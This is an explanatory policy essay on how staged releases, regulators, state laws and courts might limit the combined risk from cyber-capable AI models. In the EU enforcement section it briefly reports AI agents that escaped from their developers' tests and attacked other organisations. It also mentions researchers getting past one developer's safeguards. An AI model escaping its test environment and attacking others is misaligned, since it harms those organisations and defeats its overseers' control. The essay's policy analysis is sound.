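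Starting with large organisations makes sense for security because a repair to a widely used operating system or browser protects hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But this reason applies much less to companies that sell security services than to those that maintain widely used software.

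Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need access to the most advanced cyber tools. A programme with 200 partners can reach only a tiny fraction of them. Open applications with published criteria, such as the three tiers of October, are fairer than invitations, but they also admit more people whom the developer knows little about, so the chance that an attacker gets through rises as the programme grows. A board with no stake in the partners' business could decide how to make this trade-off, and Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over its large cybersecurity projects.

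### A few months' head start

Even a strict staged release loses much of its effect once someone publishes an equally capable open model. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. Three months after Mythos Preview first completed an attack on the institute's simulated network, the open model Kimi K3 also completed one, though in only one of ten attempts. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards.

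Those who favour staging reply that even a short delay lets defenders repair their software first. How much the delay helps depends on how fast they can repair flaws. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 dangerous flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access repair 100 a month. If an open model with the same ability appears after four months, 600 flaws will remain, whereas defenders repairing 250 a month would have fixed them all.

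The figures from Project Glasswing show how slow repairs can be. By 22 May Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to open-source developers, who had repaired 75. Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, quotes the company's count for all severities as 97 known repairs out of 1,596 reports. If all 75 repairs were made in the six weeks after the launch, the rate was about 50 a month. At that rate the remaining 455 would take another nine months, longer than the estimated lag of open models.

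This probably understates the pace of repairs. Many of the reports were recent, software developers conventionally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some developers fix flaws without announcing it. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. But several open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Users also have to install each repair before it protects them.

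Organisations that repair their own code did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product repaired more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, so some of the benefit to defenders did not depend on the restricted model.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details while almost none of the flaws have been repaired. The AI Security Institute's results are independent evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at carrying out attacks, though the Institute did not measure how well the model finds flaws across real software. In a sample of 1,752 open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical,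 checked mostly by outside security firms, about 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were in fact high or critical. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use, but much less reason once those flaws are repaired.

A developer can make the head start more useful by paying to repair flaws as well as find them. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at the launch, along with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. In June it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them. The number of urgent repairs users have installed is a better guide to when to widen access than the number of flaws found or months passed. If an open model with the same abilities appears before those repairs are finished, holding back the hosted model protects much less, and defenders without access need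 it more.

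## What can regulators do when no single release is decisive?

A developer that holds back a model can't stop a rival from publishing an equivalent one, and it rarely knows what the rival's tests showed. A regulator with authority over all the leading developers can demand those results, compare them and set rules for everyone. It can therefore limit the total risk even when each developer correctly claims that its own release adds little.

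### What a regulator can see and limit

Suppose five companies each average one serious near miss a year, such as an AI agent entering a network without permission, and this year each records two. If these events happen independently, a company whose underlying rate hasn't changed will still record two or more in 26 per cent of years, so none of the five has much reason for alarm. But a regulator that receives all the reports sees ten events instead of the expected five, and if the rates hadn't changed, it would see ten or more in only 3 per cent of years.

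Companies already share some information voluntarily. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five leading US developers give the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, access to models before release. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by the time of that report. But CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

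How a regulator should limit total harm depends on how the harms from different models combine. If misusers can choose among models, the most helpful one determines the total, so a common minimum standard works as a cap. For example, if misusers succeed in 30 of 1,000 attempts without AI and in 110 with any of four equally capable models, a rule that makes all four companies limit their models to 60 successes reduces the total to 60.

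Harms to ordinary users add up across chatbots. If four chatbots have 50 million users each, and each seriously harms one user in a million per year, together they seriously harm 200 people a year. If use doubles, so does the harm, even though every company still meets the same standard. To hold the total at 200, the regulator has to lower the permitted rate as use grows or set a limit on total harm and divide it among the companies.

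### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models because of their *systemic risk*, meaning risk that comes from the models' most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through the many products that use them. Examples in the Act's recital 110 include models that copy themselves and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting an entire city. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these duties currently apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

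Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. But each developer assesses only its own models, and the Act doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for assessing the combined risk from all developers' models.

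Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a company describes scenarios in which its model could cause harm and estimates how likely and how severe each risk is. It also decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and goes ahead only if the assessed risk stays within that level by a safety margin. The company will often have to use methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless it can show that a less advanced one conclusively rules out the risk. But each company chooses its own acceptable level, so two signatories can accept very different risks.

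*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lets companies compare a new model with an existing one. Signatories normally need independent outside evaluators, but there is an exemption for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. This is a better test than a comparison with the most dangerous model available, because a reckless rival can't lower the standard. It still doesn't limit total risk, because each similar model adds its own risk of accidents.

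The Code appears to let a company protect its weights less strictly if comparable open models exist. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may also cite competitors to justify relaxing its safeguards against misuse.

#### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also order a company to withdraw a model, which would work for a hosted service but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

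The Commission could ask every developer to run the same tests and use the results to estimate the total risk. That would take a lot of staff, and the whole evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from their tests and attacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated this as the first real test of the rules. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* later reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not until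 January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

The outcome may depend on whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* interpreted it more broadly, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but that they do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Neither interpretation establishes whether the Commission can restrict a model that adds only a little to a total risk that is already high.

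### "Materially contribute" in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require developers of advanced models to manage catastrophic risks. Anterola and colleagues summarise these as risks of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

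Under this definition in California's SB 53, the damage must come from a single incident, so a small share in many separate harms doesn't count. This excludes the billions of dollars in phishing losses that Anterola and colleagues attribute to public access to a model like Mythos, because those losses come from many small crimes. SB 53 also covers only certain kinds of incident, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

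A small share in one very large harm is harder to classify. Suppose terrorists use three models to make a biological weapon. The first helps them obtain the pathogen, the second solves a problem in growing it, and the third translates a shipping form. The first two probably contributed materially, and the third probably did not. The developers of the first two could not easily escape the definition by showing that a rival's model would have given the same help, because the definition concerns what a model contributed, not what would have happened without it.

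Another part of SB 53 supports this interpretation. The law excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. California has in effect set the baseline at what is available without foundation models, so a developer can point to a textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot.

But even a risk that meets the definition doesn't stop a release. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing these risks, report on new models, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The companies still choose their own thresholds, and the law sets no limit on the risk from any one model or from all models combined. The law does give the state information that it could use to set such a limit later.

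Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the results support its conclusions, which readers of a public report often can't. But if the auditor judges each company only against its own framework, all of them could pass while the total risk kept rising. Auditors who examined several companies with the same tests could tell the state much more.

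#### Will federal law replace the state rules?

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by barring states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main tools in the state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

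Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is rewriting it. Her version would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would also expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build new models. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that carry a catastrophic risk. None of the state rules described here gives a regulator that power.

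Industry representatives object mainly to the cost of following many different laws. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association said that inconsistent rules would burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is projected extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

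Cost is a better argument for having a single set of rules than for having weak rules. A single national test would be cheaper than fifty different tests, and its results would be easier to combine. But if a national law also blocked stronger state rules for several years, it could leave everyone with the wrong test. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, told the same audience that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

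### GPT-5.6 and the customers the government approved

The US government had influenced one major release before Congress passed any such law. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models qualify. Developers of those models could then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing of model releases.

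The agencies had 60 days to design this review, but OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 sooner. In late June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked for a limited release and would approve access "customer by customer", The Information reported. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI described the process more mildly, saying that it shared customers' names and the government gave feedback.

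CAISI then tested the model further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for the release. A White House official denied this, saying that companies don't need permission and make their own release decisions.

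#### The case for the delay

OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, had improved most in finding and exploiting software flaws. Quartz (2026) reported that the company and the administration considered it about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5. In OpenAI's tests, it found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but didn't produce a working attack, so the company rated it below its Critical level. Officials had good reason to want an independent check, and OpenAI used the time to attack its safeguards for two more weeks.

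The delay was also short: 13 days is about 2 per cent of a model's useful life if it stays useful for 18 months. That allowed time for testing but gave defenders very little, since even the serious flaws that Project Glasswing's partners found took two weeks on average to repair.

CAISI had agreements to test other companies' models as well as OpenAI's. Unlike OpenAI, the government could therefore in principle use its own tests, rather than rivals' published claims, to judge how much GPT-5.6 added to what was already available. No public account shows whether it did so.

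#### The complaints

OpenAI complied with the Trump administration's request to limit its next model release but objected to making the process permanent. In a statement quoted in McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026), the company said the process kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) adds that American companies are competing with increasingly capable open models from China, whose developers face no such request.

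Other critics worried about the government's discretion. Jonathan Iwry, a legal scholar quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), had called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". With no published criteria and no appeal, officials could favour some companies and punish others. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised the same fear about the order's plan for choosing partners.

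Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department banned foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It gave about 90 minutes' notice, too little for Anthropic to separate users by nationality. OpenAI was able to negotiate a preview for GPT-5.6, a model of similar ability. Researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's models, but without written criteria, outsiders could not tell how much this explained the different treatment.

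The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Some of the tests need to stay secret so that developers can't train models to pass them and attackers can't learn from them. Those reasons don't justify hiding the rules on who decides, how long a review can last and how a company can contest the result.

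### Monitoring open weights since 2024

The US government had considered restrictions on open weights two years earlier. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised President Biden, at his request, against restricting open weights at that time, because the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled out needing them later. The NTIA also wanted the government to collect evidence on the marginal risk of open models, compare it with agreed warning signs and be ready to act.

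This advice was reasonable for the models of 2024. It isn't evidence that the open models of 2026 are safe, since at least one of them, Kimi K3, has completed a simulated attack on a company network. Monitoring also comes too late for any model whose weights are already public.

Later policy followed the first half of the advice more clearly than the second. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models. CAISI continued to test them. But the government hasn't published a level of risk at which it would act, and the June 2026 order bars using its voluntary review as a basis for requiring developers to get permission to publish a model. The review could still be especially useful before a developer publishes weights.

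### Several contributors in court

If regulators don't act in advance, people harmed by AI can try to sue. A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. That is difficult when many parties contributed and none was decisive, as courts found in asbestos cases.

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the UK's highest court considered the cases of workers who had inhaled asbestos at several employers and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Medical science couldn't show whose fibres had caused it. Under the ordinary test, every employer could have escaped liability by arguing that another might have caused the disease. The judges instead held each negligent employer liable because it had materially increased the risk.

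California's Supreme Court reached a similar result in a different way in *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997). In California, a claimant must show that a company's product was a substantial factor in the total dose of asbestos, and so in the risk of cancer, but need not show that fibres from that product caused the tumour.

Courts then have to decide how much each contributor pays. Suppose three companies were responsible for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the exposure behind a $10 million loss, and the first is bankrupt. The victim recovers $5 million if each company pays only its share, but can recover all $10 million from the other two if each is liable for the whole loss. In 2006 the British judges limited each company to its share in these cases, but within months Parliament made each liable for the whole loss in mesothelioma cases.

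The second rule would give AI developers a strong reason to care about each other's safeguards. However, courts have treated the asbestos rules as exceptions and may not extend them to AI. The employers in *Fairchild* had all been negligent, so a developer that took reasonable care would have a defence. A developer could also argue that the criminal who used its model was the real cause of the harm. With open weights, there may be no record of which model the criminal used.

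Lawsuits also come too late for the worst harms. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the prospect of liability gives companies too little reason to prevent one. Liability could work much better for fraud or bad medical advice, where losses are smaller and records often exist.

### Dividing a limit on the total

A regulator that wants to divide responsibility before any harm occurs faces the same problem as these courts. In the earlier example with four equal models, any one model alone would raise misusers' successes by 80, from 30 to 110. Attributing 80 to each developer would give a total of 320, four times the real increase. Attributing to each developer only what its model adds to the other three would give a total of zero.

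The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for such cases, averages what each model adds over every possible order of release. Here a model adds 80 if it is released first and nothing otherwise, so each developer's share is 20 and the shares add up to the true total of 80.

Under this method, developers also get credit for safeguards that appear useless on their own. If one developer adds filters that hold its model to 60 successes, the total stays at 110 because misusers can use the other three models.

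| Developers with filters | Successes added by all models | Share of a developer with filters | Share of a developer without |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | – | 20 |
| One | 80 | 7.5 | 24.2 |
| All four | 30 | 7.5 | – |

If developers paid for oversight or software repairs in proportion to their shares, the first to add filters would save money immediately, and the others would have a reason to follow. This is a weaker tool than a cap, but nobody would have to decide which release used up the allowance.

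A binding cap would need much better evidence, because it would depend on estimates of attempted misuse and damage that can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A company that lost a product because of such an estimate could reasonably challenge it.

A more practical version would use the total to trigger a review. Every six months, the regulator could test all the leading models against the same fixed baseline. If the success rate with the most helpful model passed a limit, the regulator would raise the minimum safeguards for every developer. This approach would need only the test results, which are the most reliable part of the evidence.

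#### Common minimum thresholds

Such a minimum would also replace some of the thresholds that developers now write for themselves. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. They found that companies often don't explain in their frameworks why they chose a threshold or how their test results relate to the likelihood and severity of harm. Anterola and colleagues argue that a common minimum would reduce the pressure to copy whichever company has the weakest rules.

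A computing threshold that covers only the largest models will miss harms that come from many small ones. The thousands of deepfake models on Civitai were modified versions of image generators that took far less computing to train than the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Exempting small developers keeps costs down, so regulators probably need to address these harms through the websites that distribute the models and the people who misuse them.

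#### Incident reporting

Incident reporting requires the least agreement about risk, because companies only have to report what happened. The EU's Code gives them as little as two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These reports can't warn regulators of the first catastrophe of a new kind unless smaller failures come before it.

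Reporting can also discourage honesty if it leads to an investigation. The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic concern incidents that the companies disclosed themselves, and a company that expects an investigation may look less carefully for the next incident. Regulators could reduce this problem by punishing companies much more heavily for concealing an incident than for one they report promptly and fix.

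#### Models from other countries

The most serious objection to all these measures is that a regulator's authority ends at the border. If a foreign developer publishes an open model that allows 110 successes, limiting every domestic model to 60 won't stop misusers who know about the foreign model and can run it. The EU's rules apply to any developer, including a Chinese one, that puts a model on the EU market, but people can still download a model from a server outside the EU.

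The objection is weaker for harms to ordinary users and for misuse by amateurs who will use whatever is on their phone. Domestic rules can also give defenders several months before an equivalent open model appears.

When such a foreign model appears, someone has to decide whether the benefits of domestic safeguards still outweigh their drawbacks. Each company now makes that judgement itself, with limited information about its rivals and a commercial interest in the answer. A regulator could test the foreign model, publish the result, and change the minimum safeguards for every company, or keep them if they still stopped enough people from misusing models.
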